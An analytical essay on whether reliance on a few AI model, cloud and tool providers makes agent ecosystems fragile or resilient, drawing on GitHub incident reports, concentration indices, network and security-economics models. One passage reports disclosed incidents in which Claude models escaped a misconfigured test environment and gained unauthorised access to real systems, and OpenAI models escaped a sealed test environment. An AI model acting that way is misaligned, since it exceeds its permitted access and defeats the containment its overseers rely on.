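# Does dependence on a few AI providers make agent ecosystems more fragile or more resilient?

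## What is concentrated in an agent ecosystem, and what "fragile" means

An AI agent is a software system in which a language model works towards a goal over many steps, calling tools and acting on the results with limited human supervision. Most organisations that use agents rent a model from one company, computing power from another and tools from several more, and each of those companies may serve thousands of other customers. A *provider* is a company that supplies a model, computing power or a tool that other people's agents depend on. A *hub* is a provider that a large share of all agents depends on.

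People disagree about whether relying on a few large providers makes agents fragile. Some point out that a fault at one of these providers reaches all its customers at once. Others reply that a large provider can afford better engineering and fixes faults faster than dozens of small ones could, and that spreading work over many providers introduces faults of its own. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a catalogue of 30 prominent agents, warns that reliance on a few model families creates potential single points of failure through outages, price changes and safety regressions. It adds that this reliance may simplify evaluation, since evaluators need to understand only a handful of models. Both sides tend to use "concentrated" and "fragile" loosely, so this section starts with what an agent depends on.

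### One bug fix, layer by layer

Suppose a developer hands a bug to Copilot cloud agent, a coding agent from GitHub, the Microsoft-owned site where many programmers store and review code. (GitHub's older documents call it Copilot coding agent.) According to GitHub's *Overview of Copilot cloud agent*, the agent reads the code, makes changes and runs the tests in a temporary development environment that runs on GitHub Actions, GitHub's service for automated jobs. The environment is a virtual machine in a data centre.

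The next component is the model that decides what to change. Copilot as a whole offers about 25 models from five developers, and GitHub publishes a list of where each one runs. OpenAI and Azure, Microsoft's cloud, host the GPT models. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Google Cloud and Anthropic host the Claude models. Gemini runs on Google Cloud. Azure also hosts Microsoft's own coding model and Kimi K2.7 Code, an open-weight model (its developer publishes the trained parameters) from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. A team that kept Kimi as a backup for GPT would still have Azure as a host for both models, even though one developer is Chinese and the other American.

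A *gateway* is software that sits between the agent and the models and routes requests among several providers. Copilot acts as its own gateway. According to the documentation of Pydantic, which makes Python tools for building agents, Copilot serves models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and others through one endpoint. GitHub passes GPT, Claude, Gemini and Kimi traffic through its own content filters.

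To view a web page it has just changed, the agent calls a tool server, a program that offers the model some function through a common standard, the Model Context Protocol (MCP). Two of these servers are on by default, one for GitHub and one for Playwright, Microsoft's browser-automation program, according to GitHub's *Copilot coding agent now has its own web browser* (2025). Administrators can add others. GitHub also makes the servers in a repository's settings available to its code-review agent, so a bad tool server can affect both the agent that writes the fix and the agent that checks it.

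Last, the project's tests need software packages, the libraries that programmers download from public registries such as npm and PyPI. GitHub owns npm, so Microsoft provides the code host, the gateway, the default browser tool and the main JavaScript registry, whichever model the developer picks. Microsoft also hosts several of the models, and GitHub is moving its own main application onto Azure, Microsoft's cloud. In its June availability report, GitHub (2026) said that Azure's share of that application's traffic had peaked at 45 per cent, lower than it had hoped, because it had paused the move for about a month after a stability incident on 21 May.

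The bug fix needs all these layers at once. If each of five layers works 99.5 per cent of the time and they fail independently, all five work at the same time only about 97.5 per cent of the time.

Agents that offer a choice of models can still depend on a single compute provider, as a GitHub outage in February 2026 showed. GitHub (2026) reported that a loss of telemetry set off a chain of failures in which security policies wrongly blocked data that its compute provider needed to create or delete virtual machines. Copilot coding agent, Copilot code review, the security scanner CodeQL and the update tool Dependabot all degraded in every region. Switching from Claude to GPT would not have helped, because new jobs had no machine to run on. Jobs on machines that customers ran with other providers were not affected.

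A fault at the model layer a month earlier affected much less. GitHub's *Incident with Copilot* (2026) records that on 6 January, a problem at an upstream provider caused up to 14.17 per cent of requests to one model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, to fail, while the other models kept working. Engineers call the set of services that a single fault can bring down a *fault domain*. The February fault domain included a whole family of products, and users could not tell its size from the model menu.

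### Putting a number on concentration

Economists measure concentration with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, H for short. Write each provider's share of the market as a fraction, square it, and add up the squares:

H = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

With three providers holding shares of 50, 30 and 20 per cent, H is 0.25 + 0.09 + 0.04 = 0.38. A single provider gives 1, and five equal providers give 0.2. Competition lawyers often multiply H by 10,000, which gives 3,800 in the first case.

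The inverse of H is the number of equal-sized providers that would be just as concentrated, which in the example is 1 / 0.38, or about 2.6. H is also the chance that two agents picked at random depend on the same provider, and this is the meaning that matters for shared failure. Because H squares each provider's market share, the biggest provider gets most of the weight. In the example, the company with half the market contributes about two thirds of H.

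Each H measures concentration at a single layer. If five model companies each have a fifth of the market, H at the model layer is 0.2. If three of them rent their machines from one cloud and two from another, the cloud shares are 0.6 and 0.4, and H at the cloud layer is 0.36 + 0.16 = 0.52. One in five pairs of agents then shares a model provider, while more than half share a cloud. These numbers are invented, but the Copilot menu has the same structure.

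H also does not account for how hard it is to switch providers. An agent whose owner can move it to a rival in a minute counts as much as one that would need six months of rewriting.

### What the current figures cover

The best official numbers come from finance. The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates the conduct of UK financial firms, published their fourth survey, *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), on 26 October 2026. According to a law firm's summary, Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026), the three largest cloud and compute providers account for 79 per cent of the provider relationships that firms reported. The three largest sellers of access to models over an API, the interface through which other software calls a model, account for 54 per cent. In the previous edition, the Bank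 of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), the shares were 73 per cent for clouds and 44 per cent for models.

That looks like a steep rise in two years, but some of it may be an artefact of the survey. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) cautions that the mix of respondents and the scope of the questions changed between editions, that most of the detailed findings rest on 105 full responses out of 196, and that the results describe the participating firms, not the sector. Counting relationships also gives a minor chatbot contract the same weight as the model behind a bank's fraud checks. And a three-firm share leaves a wide range of possible values for H. If three firms hold 54 per cent and all the others are tiny, H could be anywhere from about 0.10, if the three are equal, to nearly 0.29, if one of them holds almost all of that share.

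The survey helps with what H does not measure. Lewis Silkin reports that firms rated many of their cloud relationships as both highly critical and hard to replace, and that only a minority had tested a plan for leaving.

Cambridge Judge Business School's *2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026) gives worldwide figures for the same industry. Of the industry respondents, 76 per cent used OpenAI's models, 57 per cent Google's, 35 per cent Anthropic's and 15 per cent those of DeepSeek, a Chinese developer. These usage rates overlap, so they are not market shares and cannot be used to calculate H. They add up to 183 per cent, so the average respondent used nearly two of the four providers. This is some evidence that firms diversify, but it does not show whether any one agent could switch from its usual model to another, since different departments may simply have contracts with different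 providers.

The catalogue by Staufer and colleagues is the closest thing to a census of agents themselves. They screened 95 candidates, kept 30, and used public documents and some correspondence with the companies to record what each one runs on. Nearly all of the 30 rely on GPT, Claude or Gemini, and the exceptions are mostly from Chinese developers with their own models. Nine let the user choose among providers. This is more common in products for businesses, though HubSpot's agent builder supports only OpenAI's models and picks one automatically. The catalogue stops at 31 December 2025, counts every product equally however many people use it, and leaves out agents that only write code, including GitHub Copilot, the agent in the example above.

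Cloud market share figures usually come from Synergy Research Group, a market-research company that estimates what enterprises spend on cloud infrastructure. Synergy's *Cloud Market Share Trends* (2025) put the combined share of Amazon, Microsoft and Google at 63 per cent in the third quarter of 2025, up from 61 per cent two years before. CRN's *Cloud Market Share Q2 2026* (2026) reports that Synergy's estimate had reached 67 per cent by the second quarter of 2026.

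The providers' individual market shares allow a rough estimate of H. TechInsights' *GenAI Helps Drive Quarterly Cloud Revenues to $119 Billion* gives Synergy's figures for the last quarter of 2025 as 28, 21 and 14 per cent. Their squares add up to 0.14. The remaining 37 per cent of the market could add at most 0.05, and only if every other provider were as large as Google, at 14 per cent. H for cloud spending is therefore between 0.14 and 0.19, equivalent to a market of five to seven equal companies. That is much less concentrated than most talk of "three clouds" implies. However, Synergy's figures cover spending on all cloud computing, of which agents are an unknown part, and exclude compute that AI companies own and use themselves.

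There is even less data on tool software. Twenty of the 30 agents in the catalogue support MCP, and six, all of them platforms for businesses, support a second standard, Agent-to-Agent. Two agents can both use MCP without ever using the same server, so sharing a standard doesn't mean sharing a provider. Widespread adoption does make a *monoculture* possible, in which many users run the same component and one flaw affects them all. Calculating H for this layer would require counting how many tool calls pass through each server, but Staufer and colleagues recorded only which products support the standard.

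### Kinds of failure, and three meanings of resilience

An *availability failure* means that the service does not answer, or answers too slowly to use. On 9 April 2026, for example, about 84 per cent of requests for new Copilot coding agent sessions were delayed, with waits of up to 54 minutes instead of the usual 15 to 40 seconds (GitHub, 2026).

In an *integrity failure*, the service answers, but its answer is wrong, biased or influenced by an attacker. Integrity failures are harder to notice, particularly in rented systems. In the UK survey, as Lewis Silkin reports it, 77 per cent of firms relied on deep technical understanding for the AI systems they had built themselves, compared with 24 per cent for systems from outside suppliers.

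A *common-cause failure* is one event that makes several supposedly separate services fail together. The February outage at GitHub was one, and rival AI companies that rent space in the same data centre risk another. Members of the Artificial Intelligence Consortium (2026), which the Bank of England and the FCA co-chair, noted that speed, autonomy and shared dependencies can lead to correlated failures within and between firms even where the underlying models differ.

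"Resilient" is the more ambiguous word, because it has at least three meanings in this debate. A system can be resilient because it fails rarely (measured in failures per year), because little is lost when something in it fails (measured by the share of work affected and the cost of losing it), or because it recovers fast (measured in hours).

Two GitHub incidents from January 2026 rank differently depending on whether fragility is judged by speed of repair or extent of damage. On 6 January, a fault affected at most a seventh of the requests to one model and lasted 86 minutes. A week later, a configuration error during a model update disrupted Copilot's chat features across several code editors, with error rates averaging 18 per cent and peaking at 100 per cent (GitHub, 2026). The main outage ended within 46 minutes, but problems upstream at OpenAI extended a second phase of recovery by another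 35.

The same thing happens on a larger scale when people argue about providers. People who trust the large ones are mostly thinking of how rarely they fail and how quickly they recover, while people who fear them are thinking of how much goes down at once, and both can be right about the same company.

The harm from an hour of failure depends on what the agents are doing. Of the UK firms that answered the full survey, 80 per cent had deployed agents and only 2 per cent had given any of them broad autonomy. Most of these agents make recommendations and leave the decision to a person, so an outage mostly slows people down, as long as they can still do the work unaided. The harm per hour will rise as firms let agents carry out more of the work themselves. It may rise faster than the number of agents affected, because customers of a stopped firm can switch to a competitor only if the competitor's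 agents are still running.

Suppose the set of agents and the work they do stay fixed, and L is the total harm from provider failures over a year, counting both availability and integrity failures. A simple outage adds to L roughly the share of agents affected, times the hours it lasts, times the harm per hour. Moving dependence from many providers to few raises H at one or more layers. The question is whether this raises or lowers the expected value of L, and whether it raises or lowers the probability that L exceeds some very large amount. The two answers can differ, and they depend on whether the few remaining providers fail as often, and recover as slowly, as the many they replaced.

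## The case that concentration makes the ecosystem fragile

People who think concentration makes agent ecosystems fragile usually borrow arguments from network physics and computer security. Researchers in both fields developed these arguments long before companies sold access to language models, so they need adjusting to apply to a company like OpenAI or a cloud like AWS.

### Networks that break at their hubs

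Albert, Jeong and Barabási, in *Error and attack tolerance of complex networks* (2000), compared two kinds of computer-generated network, each with 10,000 nodes and 20,000 links. In the *exponential* kind, every node has roughly the same number of links. In the *scale-free* kind, most nodes have only a few links and a small number have very many. As they deleted nodes, either at random or starting with the most connected, they measured the network's diameter, which they defined as the average length of the shortest route between two nodes, and the share of nodes still in the largest cluster.

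Randomly deleting 5 per cent of the scale-free network's nodes left its diameter unchanged, because a random pick nearly always lands on a node with few links. Deleting the most connected 5 per cent doubled the diameter, and the network broke into small fragments once about 18 per cent of its nodes had been deleted in order of connectedness. The exponential network reacted in much the same way to both kinds of deletion and broke up after losing about 28 per cent of its nodes.

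Real networks were more brittle under attack. On a map of the internet with 6,209 nodes, removing a random 2.5 per cent of nodes did not change the diameter, while removing the 2.5 per cent with the most links more than tripled it. When the most-linked nodes were removed first, the map broke up after losing about 3 per cent of its nodes, and a sample of some 326,000 web pages broke up after losing 6.7 per cent.

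An agent ecosystem looks like a scale-free network, with many agents that have a few links each and a few providers that have very many. If the result applied directly, the ecosystem would survive accidents but fall apart if someone took out those providers. In a later review, *Statistical mechanics of complex networks*, Albert and Barabási noted that they had studied only the wiring, although robustness almost always also depends on how a system behaves over time.

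### One flaw everywhere, and a bigger prize

*CyberInsecurity* (Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues, 2003), written by seven security specialists, is about Microsoft Windows, which made up 94 per cent of the consumer client software sold in the United States in 2002. Its publisher was a trade association that had already warned about software monopolies during the American antitrust case against Microsoft. Geer's employer, a supplier to Microsoft, fired him over the report, as Hernandez-Castro and Rossman (2018) recount in *Measuring Software Diversity, with Applications to Security*.

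Geer and colleagues were mainly concerned about worms, programs that copy themselves from one machine to the next. The Nimda and Slammer worms spread quickly because nearly all machines had the same flaws. Geer and colleagues called this cascade failure and pointed out that a spare computer protects against a random fault, but not against a worm if the spare has the same flaw as the computer it replaces. They proposed mixing different kinds of software, with a rule that no operating system should exceed 50 per cent of the installed base in a critical industry or in government.

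Geer, in *monoculture on the back of the envelope* (2005), cited work by Sean Gorman at George Mason University that put the danger point lower, at 43 per cent of the machines communicating with one another. Geer presented two choices, which were to diversify or to embrace monoculture because identical machines allow very consistent risk management.

A monoculture can form without a monopolist. Hernandez-Castro and Rossman borrowed a measure from ecology, the effective number of species, which works like the inverse of H. Desktop operating systems scored about 1.4 on market shares from June 2013. The world's 500 fastest supercomputers scored about 1.3, even though their dominant system was free and open-source. Geer had made much the same point to a reporter ten years earlier, as *Diversity Not the Answer to Monoculture Computing* records: "If the monoculture was all Linux, it would be just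 as bad." A popular open-source tool server could therefore become a monoculture among agents even if no provider were large.

Geer, Jardine and Leverett (2020), in *On market concentration and cybersecurity risk*, shifted the focus from identical machines to large companies. They split cyber risk into the chance that attackers pick a target, the chance that they get in, and the damage if they do. Attackers go where the reward is greatest. According to one formal model the paper cites, if Windows and Mac were equally vulnerable, nobody would write malware for Macs until Macs had at least a sixth of the market.

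A big provider also has to fend off more attacks. If it defeats 99.9 per cent of them, it has about a 63 per cent chance of defeating 459 in a row and less than a 1 per cent chance of defeating 4,608. Geer, Jardine and Leverett compare this provider with a small firm that defeats only 75 per cent of attacks. A small firm that faces one attack is safer handing its security to the big provider only if that provider faces no more than 287 attacks in the same period, because 0.999 to the power of 287 is about 0.75.

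These calculations assume that the attacks are independent and that the provider learns nothing from the ones it stops. They also treat all successful intrusions alike, although getting into one employee's mailbox is far less serious than gaining control of a model. The three authors acknowledge that a series of separate barriers reverses the result, because an attacker then has to get past all of them. They also accept that antivirus companies and spam filters improve as they grow, which is the kind of argument defenders of large providers make.

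Their clearest example of damage is the 2016 attack on Dyn, which handled address look-ups for websites. The attack disrupted some 69 internet companies, including Netflix, Spotify and Twitter. If each had run its own look-up service, they argue, the same attack would have hurt only one of them. They also cite data in which the median security breach cost $77,200 when it involved a single organisation and $999,500 when it involved several. Because the second figure covers more victims, each organisation did not necessarily lose more.

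Critics doubted that diversity would help. One of them, Gartenberg, argued in the same news article that any popular system attracts attackers, and that Mac users regularly had viruses in the early 1990s, when Apple's market share was in double digits. This is evidence that size draws attacks and that switching to a rival may not bring lasting protection, but a flaw in a system with a tenth of the market still reaches only a tenth of the machines.

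### The same claim about AI

The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which over 100 experts helped to prepare, argues that relying on a few AI models creates fragility. A small number of models, mostly American and Chinese, now underpin applications in health care, finance and education that affect billions of people. A fault in one of those models can spread to every application that uses it. Developers cannot test a model thoroughly for so many uses before release, and fixing it afterwards disrupts the organisations that depend on it. The report adds that separately developed models may process information in similar ways, which would make even an ecosystem that uses several of them less diverse than it looks.

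The market does not correct concentration by itself, because customers cannot see it. *The AI Resilience Gap* (2026), a paper on how UK financial rules should treat AI, describes concentration as the result of individually reasonable decisions. Each firm picks a good model but cannot tell how many others have picked the same one. The problem is worse when agents deal with agents from other organisations. According to *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), no deployer can observe how far the whole ecosystem relies on common models.

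Shared models can also undermine backups within a single system. A developer might run several agents on the same task and expect them to catch one another's mistakes. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) uses the term "monoculture collapse" for cases where agents built on the same base model all fail on the same input. If the agents share a misconception, adding more of them can reinforce it. How far rival models share errors is a separate question that needs its own evidence.

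*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) makes the argument in terms of investment portfolios. If every agent runs its own model, faults are separate and average out as the number of agents grows. If all the agents share one model, some risk remains however many there are, and redundancy, detection and the ability to undo actions cannot remove it. The paper includes a warning that its numbers are illustrative and not from a real market, so its result shows what follows from a shared fault but not how often one happens.

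Some insurers already plan for the failure of a major model provider. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), written by a group that includes people from insurance companies, universities and AI labs, reports that over 80 per cent of deployments depend on just three model providers. Insurance works by pooling losses that mostly happen at different times, but a failure at one of these providers could bring in thousands of claims at once. The paper therefore classes losses from upstream provider failures as currently uninsurable and recommends that insurers exclude them. This recommendation is based on a judgement about possible losses, since there is little claims history.

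There is also little research. The first edition of Bengio's assessment, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), gave the same warning about single points of failure and acknowledged that few researchers had worked on predicting or mitigating them in AI. The case therefore depends heavily on whether the older arguments apply.

### Suppliers are not relays

The network argument needs the most adjustment. Albert and colleagues studied *connection networks*, in which links are routes and nodes pass traffic along them. When a hub disappears, two surviving nodes can end up far apart or disconnected. Agents and their providers form a *dependency network*, in which a link means one party needs something from another. If Anthropic's service stops, agents that run only on Claude stop too. An agent on Gemini keeps running unless it was waiting for work from one of the stopped agents.

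A dependency network therefore has no equivalent of the diameter or of the break-up points at 18 and 3 per cent. The relevant measure is the number of agents that stop, which rises in proportion to the failed provider's share, without a tipping point. But a dependency network is harsher for the failed provider's own customers. A node that loses a hub in a connection network can often reach the others by a longer route, while an agent with a single provider has no alternative. Dyn's customers were in this position in 2016, when users could not look up the addresses of their servers even if the servers were running normally.

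The finding that scale-free networks survive accidents does not carry over to agent ecosystems either. Those networks survive because a node picked at random from 10,000 is almost never a hub. But an agent ecosystem has only a few providers, and each can fail by accident. The GitHub outage of February 2026, for example, began with a loss of telemetry, without any attack.

The 2003 argument has a different problem in that it fits hosted models poorly. Geer and colleagues wrote that an attack threatens a whole society only if its target is unique and indispensable or if it cascades from machine to machine. They worried more about millions of ordinary computers run by untrained people than about unique targets, which specialists can concentrate on guarding. A hosted model belongs with the unique targets, because one company runs it, employs specialists to protect it and can change it for every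 customer. The 2003 argument about cascading attacks fits software that organisations install themselves, such as open-weight models and tool servers. The 2020 argument, that attackers keep returning to the most valuable target, fits hosted models better.

The degree of concentration also differs. Windows had over 90 per cent of its market. If three model companies have a little over 80 per cent between them, the largest could have as little as 27 per cent. The 50 per cent cap that Geer and colleagues proposed would change nothing if the largest company had less than half the market.

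### A hundred agents

A small example shows what is left after these corrections. There are 100 agents, and each uses one of five model providers. In the concentrated version, one provider serves 60 agents and the other four serve ten each, so H is 0.36 + 4 × 0.01 = 0.40. In the even version, each provider serves 20 agents and H is 0.20. The table shows how many agents stop when one provider fails.

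| Which provider fails, and on what assumption | Concentrated | Even |
|---|---|---|
| Any provider, all equally likely (average) | 20 | 20 |
| Any provider, with likelihood proportional to size (average) | 40 | 20 |
| The largest | 60 | 20 |
| The largest, and half of its customers can switch | 30 | 10 |
| The largest, and every agent also needs the output of one other agent | almost 100 | about 90 |

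If accidents are equally frequent at every provider, concentration doesn't change the average loss. One failure in five stops 60 agents and the other four stop ten each, for an average of 20, the same as in the even version. Concentration does make the worst case larger, and how much weight a rare large loss deserves is a separate question.

Concentration raises the average loss only if hubs fail more often than small providers, which could happen if size attracts attackers. If successful attacks fall on providers in proportion to their size, 60 per cent of them hit the hub, and the average loss is 0.6 × 60 + 0.4 × 10 = 40 agents, which is H multiplied by the number of agents. In the even version it would be 20. An attacker who can choose freely hits the hub and stops 60. But if the hub is so well defended that it fails a tenth as often as the others, concentration lowers the average loss.

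Switching helps, though less than the table implies, because the hub's rivals are small. When the hub fails, 30 of its customers try to move to four providers that were serving 40 agents between them, which raises demand there by 75 per cent. If those providers have a quarter more capacity than they normally use, they can take ten of the 30. The other 20 stay down, leaving 50 agents stopped in all. In the even version, the same proportion of spare capacity would make room for 20 agents when only ten needed it.

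The benefit of switching also depends on what prompts it. Chen, Cam and Xu (2021), in *Quantifying Cybersecurity Effectiveness of Dynamic Network Diversity*, simulated attackers moving through a network whose owners could choose among different operating systems and applications. Changing the software on a schedule improved security only when the owners did it widely and often, at a high operating cost. Changing it in response to detected attacks slowed the attackers most. Chen and colleagues caution that the results depend on the settings they chose, but they suggest that having several suppliers under contract may do little if nobody is ready to move between them.

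The last row of the table shows a collapse similar to the one Albert and colleagues found. This row assumes that each agent also needs the output of one other agent, picked at random. When the hub fails, its 60 customers stop, then the agents that depend on them, and so on until almost nothing is running. The even version does little better. Losing any one of its five providers stops about 90 agents on average, so there are now five companies whose failure can stop nearly everything. The assumption is extreme, but the result shows that spreading agents across providers protects them much less when the agents depend closely on one another.

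These cases are all availability failures. If an attacker instead causes an integrity failure at the hub, all 60 agents keep working, and the 30 that could have switched have no reason to. The best strategy in the simulation by Chen and colleagues would not help either, because it starts only when someone detects the attack.

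## The case that large providers make it more resilient

In the hundred-agent example, concentration lowered the average loss once the hub failed a tenth as often as its smaller rivals. People who defend large providers think hubs do fail less often, mainly because most security and reliability work costs about the same however many customers it protects. Keeping one engineer on duty for all 168 hours of the week takes at least five people working 40 hours each. Five small providers need 25 people for the cover that one large provider gets with five. The costs of auditing code and rehearsing recovery from a failed data centre also depend little on the number of customers.

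Large providers also see more faults and attacks. A fault that affects one request in a million occurs ten times a day at a provider with ten million daily requests, but only once every ten days at a provider with 100,000. The large provider can fix it sooner, and the fix protects customers who had not yet run into it. Large providers can also hire specialists whom a small firm could not keep busy, such as people who work full time trying to break out of virtual machines.

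According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company's security team began a company-wide hardening effort in early April because "our exposure was growing faster than our defenses". Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, which is more than many companies that build agents could move. It also took some researchers off model training and paused most new features. Teams had to meet strict criteria before returning to their old work, and most had done so by early summer. Among other things, Anthropic cut the number of accounts with standing access to customer data or the trained parameters of its models, and blocked outgoing traffic from its computing clusters by default.

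Anthropic also admitted that this effort had overlooked its models' security evaluations, especially those run by outside partners. In three incidents it disclosed in July, Claude models reached the internet from a misconfigured test environment and gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. Anthropic had relied largely on a single layer of protection there. It looked into its own tests only after OpenAI disclosed that models had escaped from a sealed test environment, so a provider can learn from a rival's faults as well as its own. The post gives no figures for spending or breaches avoided, so outsiders cannot tell how well the effort worked.

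### Charney against Geer

On 30 June 2004, the year after he and his co-authors published their report on Windows, Geer debated Scott Charney at the USENIX technical conference in Boston. Charney was Microsoft's chief trustworthy computing strategist and a former federal prosecutor of computer crime.

Krazit (2004), in *Usenix*, reported that Charney compared a company that buys all its software from Microsoft to Southwest Airlines, which flew only Boeing 737s. Any Southwest pilot or mechanic could work on any of its planes. If regulators grounded the 737, the whole airline would stop, but Southwest accepted that risk in return for the savings. Charney argued that a company with one software supplier also finds it easier to roll out patches and spends less on training. Geer answered that some companies never patch and their infected machines cause trouble for everyone else, but that companies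 using a different system at least do not catch the infection.

This reply is weaker against hosted models, where the provider can apply a fix for all its customers. The airline comparison has a different weakness. Southwest chose its own fleet and would lose its own revenue if the planes were grounded, whereas an AI provider chooses how much to spend on protection but its customers bear much of the loss if it spends too little.

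Charney also argued that a modest amount of diversity would achieve almost nothing, because if two operating systems each had half the market, attackers would write programs that worked on both. His main example was the Slammer worm of 2003, which infected a tiny fraction of the machines on the internet and still slowed the whole network. He said that stopping that kind of damage would require diversifying "not into two but into millions" of systems, according to eWeek's *Security experts debate danger of computing monoculture*.

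The Slammer argument holds when infected machines damage something everyone shares, which for Slammer was network capacity. An outage at a model provider mostly stops that provider's own customers. Splitting one provider into five equal ones would cut the number of agents that stop at once to a fifth, so making a difference would not require millions of providers.

Ed Felten, a Princeton computer scientist in the audience, raised his hand for both speakers. In *Monoculture Debate*, a post on a blog hosted by Princeton's CITP, he wrote that Geer was right about the danger and that Charney was right that the critics had no convincing remedy. By his account, Charney gained some support during the debate, but Geer kept a clear majority.

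### What pooling buys

Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, built a model of how much a firm should spend on protecting its information, and it allows a more exact version of the scale argument. In their model, v is the chance that an attack succeeds if the firm spends nothing extra on security. L is the loss at stake, meaning the cost of a breach multiplied by the chance that somebody attempts one. The firm spends an extra amount z, and a measures how much protection each dollar buys. In the simplest version, the chance that an attack succeeds falls to

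v / (az + 1)

The first dollars help most, and no amount of spending brings the chance down to zero. The firm chooses z to minimise its expected loss plus its spending:

vL / (az + 1) + z

It should stop where one more dollar saves exactly one dollar of expected loss, or avL / (az + 1)² = 1. Solving for z gives the best amount to spend, and putting that amount back into the first formula gives the chance of success that remains:

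z = (√(avL) − 1) / a

remaining chance = √(v / (aL))

Because L is under the square root, a firm with five times as much at stake has a chance √5, or about 2.2, times lower.

For example, let v be 0.5, a be 0.00001 and L be $400,000. Five separate firms each spend about $41,400 on security, and an attack on any one of them has a 35 per cent chance of succeeding. A single provider that carries all five losses has $2 million at stake, so it spends about $216,200, and the chance falls to 16 per cent. The five firms together spend nearly as much, about $207,100, but every dollar the provider spends protects all five customers. Total expected losses fall from about $707,000 to $316,000.

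However, the worst case, in which all five firms suffer a breach, is more likely with a single provider. The chance is 16 per cent, compared with about 0.6 per cent if somebody attacks all five separate firms and the attacks succeed or fail independently.

The factor of 2.2 is at the low end of the model's range. Gordon and Loeb also considered a second formula, in which spending lowers the chance of success to v^(az + 1). The remaining chance is 1 / (aL × ln(1/v)), which is inversely proportional to L, so the provider is five times safer than each separate firm.

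Both formulas leave out fixed costs, because Gordon and Loeb assumed that the firm already had some security in place. Adding fixed costs favours the large provider. In the example, spending the best amount on security saves a small firm a net $17,200 or so, so an entry cost of $20,000 would lead it to spend nothing and accept a 50 per cent chance of a breach. The provider saves about $467,500, so it would still pay the entry cost.

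Other assumptions matter more. The model takes the number of attacks as given. It also assumes that the firm cares only about the average outcome, which is why Gordon and Loeb excluded catastrophic losses and the protection of national assets. They also said they had not modelled a single investment that protects several sets of information with correlated risks. That is close to what a hub does, so treating five customers as one large customer extends their model.

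Finally, the calculation assumes that a dollar buys as much protection at a large provider as at a small firm. Large companies have more code and staff to protect, and if *a* were one-fifth as large at the provider, its advantage would disappear.

### The provider bears only part of the loss

When a hosted service fails, the contract usually refunds part of the fee as service credits and caps any further damages, so a customer may lose far more than the provider pays out. *Investing in Cybersecurity* (2016), a guide to the Gordon–Loeb model, describes an extension that separates a firm's own losses from those it causes to others. A firm that considers only its own interest ignores the losses it causes to others.

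If the provider bears a fraction f of its customers' losses, the remaining chance of a successful attack becomes √(v / (afL)). A provider that bears 1 per cent of the losses is ten times as likely to suffer a successful attack as one that bears all of them.

That is a large shortfall, but such a provider can still be safer than the alternatives. A provider that has 1,000 equal customers and bears 1 per cent of their losses has ten times as much at stake as a customer running its own system, and is about 3.2 times less likely to suffer a breach. A provider with n equal customers is safer than a customer on its own if it bears more than 1/n of their losses. If the alternative is several smaller providers, that share doesn't affect the comparison, because small providers cap their liability too. One large provider is still 2.2 times less likely to be breached than each of five small ones, as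 long as the small ones have enough at stake to spend anything on security.

Providers also lose future business when they fail, and Gordon and Loeb counted lost future profits as part of the loss. The prospect of losing business matters only if customers can leave. UK financial firms told the Bank of England and the FCA that many of their cloud relationships were hard to replace, so the providers that customers depend on most may have the least reason to fear losing them.

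### A bigger target

In the written text of his opening speech, *Is an Operating System Monoculture a Threat to Security?* (2004), Geer warned that "the bigger and juicier you are, the more predators you will attract".

In the Gordon–Loeb model, suppose a provider with five times the customers loses five times as much in a breach and is also five times as likely to be attacked. Its L is then 25 times that of a small firm, so it spends enough to make each attempt five times less likely to succeed. This exactly offsets the extra attempts, so the provider is breached as often as a small firm, and each breach is five times as large. In the example, it spends about $607,000, almost three times as much as the five small firms together. Under the second formula, the provider is breached a fifth as often as a small firm however many attacks it faces, so whether it is safer depends on how quickly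 extra spending stops helping.

The table applies the first formula to 100 agents, assuming that each provider spends the amount that is best for itself and that all providers bear the same fraction of their customers' losses. The average number of agents that attacks stop is scaled so that the even arrangement equals 100.

| Arrangement | H | Average loss, if all providers are equally likely to face an attack | Average loss, if attacks rise in proportion to size | Agents stopped if the largest provider fails |
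|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five providers with 20 agents each | 0.20 | 100 | 100 | 20 |
| One with 60 agents, four with 10 each | 0.40 | 91 | 100 | 60 |
| One with all 100 agents | 1 | 45 | 100 | 100 |

If size attracts no extra attacks, a single provider for everyone cuts the average loss by more than half, but one dominant provider with four small rivals cuts it by only 9 per cent. The small rivals have less at stake than equal-sized providers would, so they protect themselves less well. The scale argument is therefore much stronger for a monopoly than for a market with one dominant provider. If attacks rise in proportion to size, neither arrangement lowers the average loss, and both make the worst case larger.

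Attackers may also respond to defences. In *A Model of Information Security and Competition* (de Cornière and Taylor, 2024), hackers attack firms more often if they have more customers and less often if they have fixed more of their vulnerabilities. Fixing half of the remaining vulnerabilities halves both the number of attacks and the share that succeed, so successful attacks fall to a quarter. A provider with five times as many customers as a rival would therefore suffer no more successful attacks if it left about 45% as many vulnerabilities open. *Cyber Risk in General Equilibrium* (Baksy and Caratelli, 2026) also assumes that attackers weigh the larger gain from attacking a large firm against its stronger defences. Both papers model firms in general, so how attackers divide their effort among AI providers is still an open question.

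### Weak competition

A provider whose customers have nowhere else to go may spend less than the best amount on security. Charney's account of the software industry supports this worry. An audience member's notes, chd (2004), in *USENIX '04*, record him saying that as a prosecutor in the early 1990s he had asked the dominant vendors to take security seriously, and they had told him that the market cared far more about features and ease of use. He also described security as a cost centre and conceded that Microsoft's security push for Windows Server 2003 came only after its engineers had written the code. Microsoft already had the size and money that the scale argument relies on. According to Krazit, Charney answered that customers had not demanded security in the past but had begun to.

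More competition does not necessarily fix this. De Cornière and Taylor studied two firms that sell similar products. Because hackers prefer the larger firm, each new customer makes a product slightly riskier for the others, which reduces what a firm gains by cutting its price. Better security weakens this effect, so the firms compete harder on price. Both therefore always spend less on security than would be best for society, and sometimes less than a monopolist would. The shortfall is largest when breaches harm customers the most.

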